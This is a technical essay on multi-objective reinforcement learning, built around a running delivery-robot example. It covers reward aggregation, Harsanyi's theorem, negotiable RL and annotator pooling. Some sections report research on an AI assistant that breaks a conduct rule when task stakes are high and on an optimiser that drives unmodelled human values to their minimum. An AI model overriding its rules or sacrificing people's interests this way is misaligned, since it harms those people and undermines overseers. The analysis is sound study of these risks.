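Vamplew and colleagues reply that reward vectors are more general than single rewards, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. They also point out that goals change. When the weights change, an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again, but one that has seen the separate rewards can use successor features instead. This argument is stronger than the one about dents because it holds whether or not the agent may randomise.

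Vamplew and colleagues also have practical and ethical reasons for keeping objectives separate. Like Hayes and colleagues, they think engineers shouldn't be the ones to choose the trade-offs. The engineers of a self-driving car, for example, are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. An agent with separate objectives can report which trade-off led to a bad outcome, and can hand the decision to a person when it is unsure which trade-off people would want. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

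They concede that an agent trained on a single reward could develop its own internal objectives, much as evolution gave animals hunger and thirst, but they consider it more practical to design the objectives explicitly.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, and much of their disagreement is about when to combine the objectives and who should do it. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the user's utility is ultimately a single number, but argue that it may be impossible or unwise to fix the formula for it before the agent learns. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They recommend giving the agent the reward vector and a utility function, so that the agent combines the objectives itself.

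### Which goals a single reward can express

Whether one reward can express every goal depends on what "express" means. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a goal as a ranking of all policies, which a reward expresses if it produces the same ranking. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can do this only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

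Except in degenerate cases, this excludes many natural goals. One is a lexicographic ranking, which compares policies on comfort first and uses parcels only to break exact ties. Suppose one mixture of the robot's policies is worth (6, 5.5) and another (7, 5.49). The lexicographic ranking puts the first ahead, but a weighted sum does the same only if w is below about 0.01. A smaller difference in comfort would require a still smaller weight, and at w = 0 the sum can't break ties. Skalse and Abate also rule out ranking policies by how many objectives reach a threshold, by their lowest return, or by one objective subject to a minimum on another.

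Skalse and Abate concede that every stationary deterministic policy has some reward that makes it optimal. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Silver and colleagues also note that a suitable reward can induce any behaviour. Skalse and Abate use the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. A designer who could specify the right action in every state would also have little need for training.

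The theorem covers only Markov rewards, but Silver and colleagues let rewards depend on everything that has happened so far, so their rewards can express more goals. Suppose the robot's only reward comes at the end of a run and equals its parcel count if it has earned at least 7 comfort points, and 0 otherwise. Fast and Balanced then score 0, Careful scores 2 and Detour scores 4. A single reward can therefore select Detour, even though no weighted sum can.

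Such a reward is harder to learn from. As Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain for a similar threshold, something outside the agent has to keep the running totals, and the agent receives no reward until the end. To plan well, the agent must know the totals too. With 0 to 10 parcels and 0 to 9 comfort points, there are 110 combinations of totals for each physical state. Roijers and colleagues warn that this growth in the number of states can make the converted problem intractable.

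Letting the reward depend on history still doesn't help if the goal is a non-linear function of the averages over many runs. Suppose the operator wants as many parcels as possible with an average of at least 5 comfort points. Fast, at (10, 1), misses the minimum. Careful, at (2, 9), meets it with 2 parcels. Using each on half the runs gives (6, 5), which meets it with 6 parcels, so the operator prefers the mixture to either one alone. No single reward, whatever it depends on, can rank the mixture above both, because the expected return of a mixture is the average of its components' expected returns.

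Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't, in general, express risk aversion such as preferring a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. A reward given at the end of each run can express it, because the utility then depends on what happened in that run. Silver and colleagues are therefore right about risk only if the reward may depend on history.

These results show that a fixed weighted sum can express fewer goals than single rewards in general can, and that even a single reward can't express every goal. They don't refute the hypothesis that maximising one reward is enough to produce intelligent abilities.

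### Constraints as weights

A constraint is a common non-linear goal. Roijers and colleagues explain that any policy that meets the constraint ranks above any policy that doesn't, however well the second does on the other objectives. A weighted sum has no such strict priorities, but if the agent may randomise, every constraint on an average corresponds to some weighting.

For the operator who wants an average of at least 5 comfort points, the best policy uses Balanced on 80% of runs and Fast on 20%, which gives 7.6 parcels and exactly 5 comfort points. Moving from Balanced to Fast gains 3 parcels and loses 5 comfort points, or 0.6 parcels gained per comfort point lost. At w = 0.625, one comfort point counts as much as 0.6 parcels in the weighted sum, so Balanced, Fast and their mixture all tie for best.

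In general, let c be the required comfort and λ a non-negative price per comfort point. Then

the most parcels possible under the constraint ≤ the maximum, over all policies, of parcels + λ(comfort − c)

because the last term is never negative for a policy that meets the constraint. In a finite model where some policy meets the constraint, a theorem called linear programming duality implies that the two sides are equal at some price. With c = 5 and λ = 0.6, both are 7.6.

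However, training on the matching weights doesn't enforce the constraint, because Fast is also optimal at w = 0.625 and earns only 1 comfort point. The same weight matches every minimum between 1 and 6, so the agent can't learn from it which minimum the operator wants. If only the four unmixed policies are available, there may be no matching weight, as with a minimum of 7, where the best of them is Detour.

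The matching weight also changes with the environment. Suppose the parcels become smaller and the robot can carry twice as many, so that Fast yields (20, 1), Balanced (14, 6), Careful (4, 9) and Detour (8, 7). The constraint still leads to the same 80/20 mixture, with 15.2 parcels and 5 comfort points. Each extra comfort point now means 1.2 fewer parcels, so the matching weight on parcels falls from 0.625 to about 0.45. At w = 0.5, where Balanced was clearly best before, Fast now scores 10.5 and Balanced scores 10. A robot using that weight would switch to Fast, and comfort would drop from 6 to 1, although nobody had changed the weights.

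A training algorithm can search for the right weight on comfort, raising the weight when comfort is below the minimum and lowering it when comfort is above. The operator then sets only the minimum and leaves the weight to training.

### Objectives left out of the sum

Designers may also leave an objective out of the reward, which gives it a weight of zero. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies when this does harm. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute must stay within a limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's objective increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually until its objective approaches the highest feasible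 value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would then rise, so the state couldn't be final.

An omitted attribute at its floor may do little harm. The second theorem gives the exact condition under which harm is guaranteed. For every level of human utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and are possible with the available resources, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). This condition holds if and only if, for any chosen level of human utility, a low enough floor on any omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends at or below that level. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world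 far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world undesirable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler sufficient conditions: utility and cost are each a sum of terms, one for each attribute; the cost of another unit of an attribute never falls below some positive amount; and the utility gained per unit of cost never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.

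For example, suppose parcels p and comfort c share a budget, p + c ≤ 10, and human utility is −e⁻ᵖ − e⁻ᶜ, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With 5 units of each, utility is about −0.01. A robot rewarded only for parcels lowers comfort to its minimum, which reduces utility to about −1 if the minimum is 0 and about −20 if it is −3. If human utility were instead p + c, the extra parcels would exactly offset the lost comfort. The set of acceptable states would be unbounded, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

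A positive weight doesn't always prevent this. With the same budget, a robot with weights of 0.6 on parcels and 0.4 on comfort gains 0.2 for every unit it moves from comfort to parcels, so it also reduces comfort to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, and its objective matches human utility for the others, then any gain on its objective also raises human utility. This requires the robot to recognise attributes that nobody told it about. People can also keep updating the objective, but in the worst case they still can't do better than switching the robot off immediately. If the robot never lowers omitted attributes without a benefit to its objective, people can build the objective from the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one uses. Small improvements in the objective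 then improve human utility, although people have to revise the list of attributes as the world changes.

### Rules that a valuable task can outweigh

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a rule of conduct that does have weight. In their example, someone asks an AI assistant to share a document. The assistant can complete the task by sending it or observe a rule by withholding it. The task stakes u_T rise with the urgency of the request, and the conduct stakes u_C rise with the sensitivity of the document. Under what they call a fixed linear policy, the probability of sending the document is

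f = σ( θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and θ_T and θ_C are fixed, non-negative weights on the two objectives.

If θ_T is above zero, this probability rises with u_T and approaches 1, however large u_C is. It reaches one half when u_T equals θ_C u_C/θ_T, a threshold Brennan and colleagues call the "price" of the rule. Their numerical example uses weights of 2.18 on the task and 2.98 on conduct. With those weights and conduct stakes of 2.5, the threshold is 3.4, and the agent breaks the rule 29% of the time at task stakes of 3 and 99.6% of the time at task stakes of 6.

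This result follows from the formula alone and would hold for any function that rises continuously from 0 to 1, but it requires the task stakes to have no upper limit. If the designer can cap them, a large enough weight on conduct keeps violations rare, though the formula never makes their probability exactly zero.

To measure what this costs, Brennan and colleagues model a population of copies of an agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and a share f of them take the task action. The environment then rewards either the task or the conduct action. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none. The model makes three assumptions:

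- Situations and rewards are independent from one generation to the next, with fixed probabilities that the agents can't influence.
- The same action earns the reward for every copy, and selection is all or nothing.
- The population is large enough for f to be an exact share.

If people reward the task with probability p in a situation, the long-run growth rate there is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

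which is highest when f = p. For p = 0.8, a copy that always takes the task action earns the reward 80% of the time, while the average copy in the best population earns it only 68% of the time. But if every copy always takes the task action, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The growth lost by choosing any other f is the KL divergence between p and f.

Setting θ_T to zero stops urgent tasks from outweighing the rule, but it also keeps f at or below one half, which reduces growth wherever people usually reward the task. The best fixed weights also lose growth if, in at least one situation, people never reward the task, and if two of the situations where people reward both actions have stakes in different proportions.

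The numerical example has 144 situations, and in 60 of them people never reward the task. The best weights lose 0.074 in growth rate per generation, so after 100 generations the population is less than a thousandth of the size it could have been. A policy that counts how often people reward each action in each situation loses only 0.005 after 20,000 generations. Its choices depend on the counts and not on the stakes, so a more urgent request can't change them.

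That alternative has its own weakness. Suppose the agent meets a situation 100 times while people reward only conduct, and then enters a training environment that rewards only the task. With equal starting counts, at least half of the copies break the rule only after 100 exposures there. But an evaluator who checks one copy's decision at each exposure will more likely than not see a violation within 12 exposures. Brennan and colleagues also stress that the policy learns what people reward, which may not be what is right.

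A hard prohibition sets f to exactly zero in chosen situations. It never produces a violation, and no later training can undo it. It is also the growth-optimal choice if people never reward the task in those situations. If a single violation would end the deployment, the prohibition is the only policy in the comparison certain to avoid one.

The prohibition is harmful when it is mistaken. Suppose people reward the prohibited action 5% of the time. The first time they do, no copy has taken it, so the population dies out. This happens after 20 exposures on average. In a deployment of 100 copies, restored to that number after each round, the chance of surviving 139 exposures is 0.1% with the prohibition, compared with 92% for the counting policy with equal starting counts. Giving the counting policy a very strong initial bias towards conduct cuts its expected violations over 139 exposures from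 4.5 to 0.014 when the rule is right, but when the rule is wrong, its chance of survival is again about 0.1%.

These survival figures depend on the all-or-nothing selection. If copies that refuse a rewarded task still leave some descendants, always following the rule can be growth-optimal even when people occasionally reward breaking it.

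## Proofs: weights as shares of influence among people

An objective can also be one person's utility, a number that measures how good each outcome is for that person. Suppose a shopkeeper wants parcels delivered and a resident of the street wants room to walk. If the shopkeeper's utility is the delivery robot's parcel total and the resident's is its comfort total, then w is the shopkeeper's weight and 1 − w is the resident's.

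Raising w from 0.62 to 0.63 still switches the robot from Balanced to Fast and barely changes V*. But when the weights are people's shares of influence, the resident loses only a hundredth of the total weight, and their benefit drops from 6 to 1.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding people's utilities at all. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions ranks them by the expected value of some utility function. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

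- Each person's preferences meet these conditions.
- The preferences of society, or of whoever decides on its behalf, meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that society's utility v is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

v = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + b

The premises so far do not guarantee that the weights are positive. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the stronger premise that does, which is that society must rank one lottery above another if at least one person does and nobody ranks it below.

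To see why the theorem holds, note that Pareto indifference makes v depend only on the list of individual utilities, so v = F(v₁, …, vₙ) for some function F. Now take two lotteries with utility lists x and y, and toss a weighted coin to choose between them. Everyone's expected utility is the same mixture of the original two, and so is society's:

F(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y)

Only a linear function plus a constant preserves every mixture in this way. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a short geometric proof and points out that Harsanyi's proof used unnecessary assumptions.

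By the theorem, a single judgement can determine many others. If the city council is indifferent between Fast and Balanced, the shopkeeper's weight must be 0.625, the weight at which both policies score 6.625. Careful scores 4.625 at that weight, so the council must prefer both Fast and Balanced to Careful.

Fleurbaey and Mongin add that the weights are unique only if no person's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. If a third person's utility is parcels plus comfort, for example, weights of (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1) on the three people all produce the same ranking. The third person can have a zero or negative weight and still get exactly the policy they want, so a weight measures someone's influence only where their interests differ from everyone else's.

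### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises don't specify what the weights should be. They also don't provide a common unit for different people's utilities, because each utility function comes from one person's own choices, and doubling all its numbers leaves those choices unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the units.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts this criticism. She thinks the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others. She cites later versions that get equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which it doesn't matter who has which utility. But swapping two people's utilities is a sensible test of fairness only if those utilities are already comparable.

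The philosopher John Broome has suggested that the theorem can supply the comparison itself. As Nebel explains in a forum comment, Broome thinks that when we judge that one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are also judging which benefit is larger. On this view, a council that is indifferent between Fast and Balanced has decided that 3 parcels are worth as much to the shopkeeper as 5 comfort points are to the resident. This yields a unit, but nobody can use it to check whether the council's weights were fair, since it came from those weights.

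The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Suppose the resident is indifferent between a fairly quiet street and an even chance of a silent one or a noisy one. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the fairly quiet street must then be halfway between her utilities for the other two. But she may just dislike gambling, and the fairly quiet street may be only slightly better for her than the noisy one. In that case, a sum of these utilities isn't a sum of well-being, which is what utilitarians want to add up. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had proved "only linearity". Weymark added that any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, so even the linearity depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

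Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was a "camouflage operation". He saw no point in refusing to call these utilities measures of welfare if the right policy maximises a weighted sum of them. Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that "well-being", as earlier utilitarians used the word, probably didn't refer to one precise numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one.

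Fleurbaey and Mongin answer the objection more directly, by granting Sen an independent measure of well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total well-being, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. The utilitarian's ranking can then be written as a sum in two ways, one using well-being and the other using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If each person's well-being can vary independently of other people's, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's well-being is a positive multiple of their utility, plus a constant. Any other observer who satisfies the premises must therefore maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

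This answers Sen's objection if utilitarians accept Harsanyi's premises for risky choices. It does not determine the weights, which Fleurbaey and Mongin concede may be unequal.

### Equal weights and normalisation

The result of equal weighting, which looks neutral, depends on whether the weights go to objectives or to people. Equal weights on the robot's two objectives give w = 0.5 and Balanced. If three residents share the street with one shopkeeper, weighting the four people equally gives w = 0.25 and Careful.

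A designer can try to avoid choosing units by rescaling each person's utilities in a standard way before adding them. (This is separate from normalising rewards to keep training stable.) Range normalisation sets each person's worst available option to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. Both rules select Balanced in the original example. Each person's utilities have a range of 8, so range normalisation gives w = 0.5. The standard deviations are 3.03 and 2.95, so variance normalisation gives w = 0.49.

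Now add a fifth policy, Clumsy, which breaks parcels and is worth −4 to the shopkeeper and 1 to the resident. Nobody would choose it, but it changes the weights:

| Options | w, range | Choice | w, variance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.50 | Balanced | 0.49 | Balanced |
| With Clumsy | 0.36 | Careful | 0.41 | Balanced |
| With four near-copies of Clumsy | 0.36 | Careful | 0.37 | Careful |

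The Clumsy option widens the shopkeeper's range from 8 to 14, so each parcel counts for less and the shopkeeper ends up with 2 parcels instead of 7. An option that threatens the shopkeeper's interests has therefore reduced the shopkeeper's influence. Range normalisation is sensitive to a single extreme option but unaffected by copies of it. Variance normalisation is less sensitive to one extreme option, but it depends on how many versions of that option the designer happens to list.

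Both rules also discard information about how much is at stake for each person. If the resident uses a wheelchair and a close pass could injure her, while a late parcel would only annoy the shopkeeper, range normalisation still gives the difference between her worst and best outcomes the same importance as his. Some economists defend a rule of this kind, called relative utilitarianism, as a principle of equal treatment. The rule takes an ethical position on how much each person's gains should count, so it isn't a neutral way to avoid that question.

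### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people or countries that want to build a machine together but disagree about how the world works. Critch proves that if the machine's policy is Pareto-optimal by their own lights, their weights must change as the machine makes observations. After an observation o, the weights are proportional to

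w₁ × P₁(o) and w₂ × P₂(o)

where Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gave to o beforehand.

The proof starts from the fact that, if the machine may randomise, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights. E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each person's own beliefs. E₁[U₁] is the sum, over every observation o the machine might make, of P₁(o) times person 1's expected utility given o, and E₂[U₂] splits the same way. After seeing o, the machine can affect only the terms for o, which contain the factors P₁(o) and P₂(o). If the two people have the same beliefs, these factors are equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

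Suppose the shopkeeper and the resident start with equal weights, but the shopkeeper gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the resident gives it 0.2. Rain doesn't affect what any policy is worth. If it rains, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, so the robot switches from Balanced to Fast. If it stays dry, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, and the robot switches to Careful.

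Both people prefer this arrangement to Balanced in advance. The shopkeeper expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 parcels instead of 7, and the resident expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 comfort points instead of 6. Critch describes the machine as settling a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether a robot's camera will show a cake as red or green. Giving the whole cake to whoever predicted correctly has an expected value of 27 for each of them, compared with 20 for splitting it in half. Critch proves that a machine that keeps its weights fixed after looking at the cake always leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does, by that person's own estimate.

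But the shopkeeper and the resident can't both be right about the chance of rain. If it is actually 0.5, the shopkeeper averages 6 parcels and the resident 5 comfort points, so both do worse than under Balanced. They agreed to the bet only because they disagreed about that chance. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people may have the final say over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Someone who accepts this argument would reject Critch's standard of Pareto-optimality, which evaluates each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and could keep the weights fixed.

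Influence can also shift a long way. Suppose the shopkeeper and the resident start with equal weights, and the shopkeeper gives each of ten independent events a probability of 0.6 while the resident gives each 0.4. If all ten occur, the shopkeeper's weight rises to 0.98 and the resident's falls to 0.02. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens loses all influence permanently.

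Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind that moves across a grid on behalf of two people with different goals. One believes that every move succeeds, and the other believes that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeed, the agent set off towards the second person's goal, but after eight successes in a row it turned towards the first person's. Eight straight successes have a probability of only 0.17 if moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves can fail, the first move failed, which reduced the first person's weight to zero.

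Desai and colleagues also estimated the expected reward of the second person, the losing side, over the course of the run. It dropped sharply when the agent turned. They acknowledge that someone in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation, and the theorem provides no way to prevent this.

The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a machine serving only one person is Pareto-optimal too, and that a party with a good alternative may refuse to join. People might also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they have at stake. Finally, the result assumes that the parties still disagree after learning each other's beliefs, but in practice one may have evidence that the other would want to see.

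### Weights and probabilities

Critch proves the theorem by treating the weights as probabilities. The machine acts as if a hidden coin toss had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts, and it updates its estimate of the result. Barrett and Narayanan make a similar substitution for an agent that never learns which objective counts. Stuart Armstrong explains in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that, in general, weights lead to the same behaviour whether they express importance or probabilities, as long as the agent will learn nothing more about which reward function is correct.

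With equal weights, the robot picks Balanced and scores 6.5, whether the weights are probabilities or express the importance of two people. Suppose it can ask the operator which objective is correct before setting out. If the weights are probabilities, it should ask and then use Fast or Careful, depending on the answer, which scores 9.5 on average. If the weights express the importance of two people who both count, neither objective is the single correct one, so Balanced remains best. If a designer sets both weights to 0.5 without saying which reading is intended, it is unclear whether the robot may serve only one objective.

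### The worst-off person

A designer who doesn't want to choose weights can instead maximise the return of whoever does worst. Park and colleagues show that this max-min goal determines a weighting of its own:

the highest possible minimum return = the minimum of V*(w) over all weightings w

The left side can't be larger, because a policy's lowest return is at most its weighted average return, which is at most V*(w). If the agent may randomise, linear programming duality makes the two sides equal.

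For the robot, V* reaches its minimum of 6.375 at the kink at w = 0.375. Using Careful on 1/8 of runs and Balanced on the rest gives the shopkeeper 2/8 + 49/8 = 6.375 and the resident 9/8 + 42/8 = 6.375. Without mixing, the most that the worse-off person can get is 6, from Balanced.

An agent trained at that weighting may still settle on Careful, which ties with the mixture, and leave the shopkeeper with 2. Park and colleagues use a bonus for randomising to smooth out the kinks, and it also solves this problem by singling out one policy. In their three-action example, the agent approaches an even mixture of the (3, 0) and (0, 3) actions as the bonus shrinks. Each objective then averages 1.5 per step, whereas either action alone would give one objective 0.

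Max-min conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. It ranks the mixture, with a minimum of 6.375, above both Balanced and Careful, but anyone who maximises expected utility cannot rank a lottery above its best possible result. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that Peter Diamond questioned this premise in 1967. In Diamond's example, two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Society might be indifferent about who gets it and still prefer to toss a coin, because a coin toss gives both a chance.

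The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to the goals of a future AI, takes the opposite side, arguing that Harsanyi's axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition that equality should count separately, partly because that intuition is about the distribution of goods rather than utility. This argument is persuasive where utility already reflects how much each extra good matters to a person, but less so against Diamond's complaint about fair chances.

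Max-min requires a common unit as much as a weighted sum does. If the operator counts parcels in tens, Fast has value (1, 1) and every other policy gives the shopkeeper less than 1, so Fast becomes the max-min choice.

### Pooling annotators who disagree

Developers of language models often learn a reward from annotators, people who compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that

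P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If annotators disagree, fitting one reward to all their comparisons combines their preferences, even though nobody has chosen any weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the fitted reward ranks answers as the Borda count does, a voting rule that orders them by their average share of wins against the others. Suppose every pair appears equally often. At the best fit, the sum of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over all rivals y′ equals the sum of y's actual win rates against them. The first sum rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher average win rate gets the higher reward.

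Suppose the annotators are shopkeepers and residents who compare the robot's four policies and always prefer the one that is better for them. The two groups rank the policies in opposite orders. Fast has the highest win rate if 51% of the annotators are shopkeepers, and Careful has the highest if 49% are. Balanced never has the highest win rate alone, although a sum weighted by headcount would select it whenever shopkeepers made up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the annotators. Under the pooled reward, even a bare majority gets its favorite policy, because comparisons record which policy someone prefers but not how strongly.

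Inconsistent answers restore some of that information, because people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the robot's totals as utilities, Balanced gets the highest reward when shopkeepers make up between 45% and 58% of the annotators. As the differences in utility shrink, this range approaches that of the headcount-weighted sum. The implicit weights therefore depend on how noisy the answers are, and also on who answers, how many comparisons each person makes and which options the developer includes.

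Pooling by majority can also leave no consistent ranking to learn. If three equal groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) address such cycles among criteria, with language models as the judges. They look for a policy that does as well as possible against a rival policy when an adversary chooses both the rival and the weights on the criteria, with a KL penalty that keeps the rival close to a reference policy. They prove that for each prompt the adversary loses nothing by putting all the weight on a single criterion, so the method in effect trains on whichever criterion is currently weakest. If each criterion stood for a group of annotators, the group that a policy served worst on a prompt would get all the weight for that prompt.

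### Recovering separate rewards from comparisons

Developers could avoid pooling by fitting a separate reward for each annotator. They would still need a common unit, and the Bradley–Terry model's unit is questionable because the model assigns larger utility differences to people who answer more consistently. If the resident's answers imply differences twice as large as before, equal weights on the fitted rewards amount to w = 1/3, and the robot switches from Balanced to Careful. She gains this influence by answering more consistently, whether or not she has more at stake.

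Separating the objectives is harder still if the comparisons don't show which objective drove each answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study an expert who compares two runs and may call them incomparable when each is better on some objective. In their model, a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives, and incomparability depends on how widely those differences are spread. They prove that the sum can be recovered from such comparisons, but the separate objectives cannot, even with unlimited data.

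With two objectives, the data don't show which is which. They also can't distinguish strong conflict between the objectives from an expert who readily calls runs incomparable, so the learned conflict may be too small by an unknown factor c. A chosen weight of w on the first learned objective is then really a weight of

0.5 + c(w − 0.5)

on one of the true objectives. If c is 0.5, an operator who asks for 0.7 on parcels gets 0.6, and the robot chooses Balanced instead of Fast. An operator who asks for 0.8 gets 0.65 and Fast if the labels are right, but if they are swapped, parcels get 0.35 and the robot chooses Careful.

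With three or more objectives, the learned rewards may also be rotated mixtures of the true ones. In one case the theorem allows, an operator who puts all the weight on the first learned objective is actually putting −1/3 on the first true objective and 2/3 on each of the others, and so trains the agent against the objective they meant to favour. Drago and colleagues prove that weights close enough to equal still produce Pareto-optimal policies, and that exactly equal weights keep their meaning. The second result holds because the model assumes that clear preferences follow the unweighted sum, which sets the unit for every objective.

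## Experiments with simulated agents

Kusari and How's theorem overstates how smoothly the optimal value depends on the objective weights, but their interpolation method could still work in practice. They tested it on three standard simulated tasks. They solved each task under several weightings, fitted a Gaussian process to the optimal values, and compared its predictions with values from training.

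### Predicting values between solved weightings

In Gridworld, an agent moves around a small grid until it reaches an exit worth +1 or −1. One move in ten goes wrong at random. Each non-exit square has a "living reward", normally −0.02, which acts as the weight on finishing quickly. Kusari and How solved the task for living rewards of 0, −0.1 and so on down to −0.5. They then predicted the value of every action in every state at four living rewards in between, and at −0.6, outside the solved range.

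Objectworld is a 10 × 10 grid with 15 coloured objects, where the reward depends on how close the agent is to objects of each colour. The positive reward ranged from 0.5 to 1, and the values at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were predicted.

| Task | Reward setting | Mean squared error | Square root of that error | Median standard deviation given by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | −0.16 | 0.00010 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
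| Gridworld | −0.23 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Gridworld | −0.37 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Gridworld | −0.45 | 0.00093 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| Gridworld, extrapolated | −0.60 | 0.050 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Objectworld | 0.6 | 0.076 | 0.28 | 0.008 |
| Objectworld | 0.7 | 0.046 | 0.21 | 0.010 |
| Objectworld | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The square root is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the rewards. In Gridworld, a typical error for weightings between solved ones is 0.004 to 0.03, which is small in a task whose exits are worth 1 and −1. Errors are much larger for weightings outside the solved range.

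The Objectworld errors are also large, and Kusari and How attribute them to the reward's non-linear dependence on the agent's position. The method's error bars did not reflect these errors, as the typical error in Objectworld is between 22 and 100 times the median standard deviation. A few badly wrong states could explain part of the mismatch, since they would have little effect on the median, but an operator most needs a warning in those states.

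Two further Gridworld tests varied the size of the exit rewards from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Within the solved range, the squared errors were at most 0.004 and often below a millionth. But these tests were easier. Kusari and How note that enlarging the negative exit reward changed only the value of the exit itself, so the method had to learn little more than a straight line.

In Pendulum, the agent has to hold a pendulum upright with as little force as possible. The penalty at each step is w₁ times the squared angle, plus w₂ times the squared speed, plus w₃ times the squared force. Kusari and How trained a neural network at w₃ = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and evaluated their predictions at 0.001, one of those four values. They don't say that they left it out when fitting the Gaussian process, so this may not be a test of interpolation. In most of the five example episodes, the predictions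 were close to the actual values.

Leaving out 0.001 would still have been an easy test. The force never exceeds 2, so moving w₃ from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the reward by at most 0.0036 per step, while the angle penalty can reach almost 10. An operator that reused the values from w₃ = 0.0001 would probably have done about as well.

### What an average error hides

The Gridworld errors are averages over all states and actions. An average squared error of 0.0001 could mean that every value is off by 0.01, or that 99 values in 100 are exact and the other is off by 0.1. Kinks would produce something like the second pattern, because different states have kinks at different weights, and only a few states are likely to be near one at any given test weighting. Kusari and How plot the predictions state by state for a living reward of −0.23. The predictions are close in every state, but −0.23 is also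 the living reward with the smallest average error.

The averages also don't show how an agent would behave if it acted on the predictions. Such an agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, so the differences between the predicted values matter more than the values themselves. Near a kink, these differences are small. At w = 0.623, the delivery robot's Balanced policy scores 6.623 and Fast scores 6.607. An error of 0.03, which is typical for Gridworld at −0.45, could rank Fast first, and pedestrians would then lose most of their comfort.

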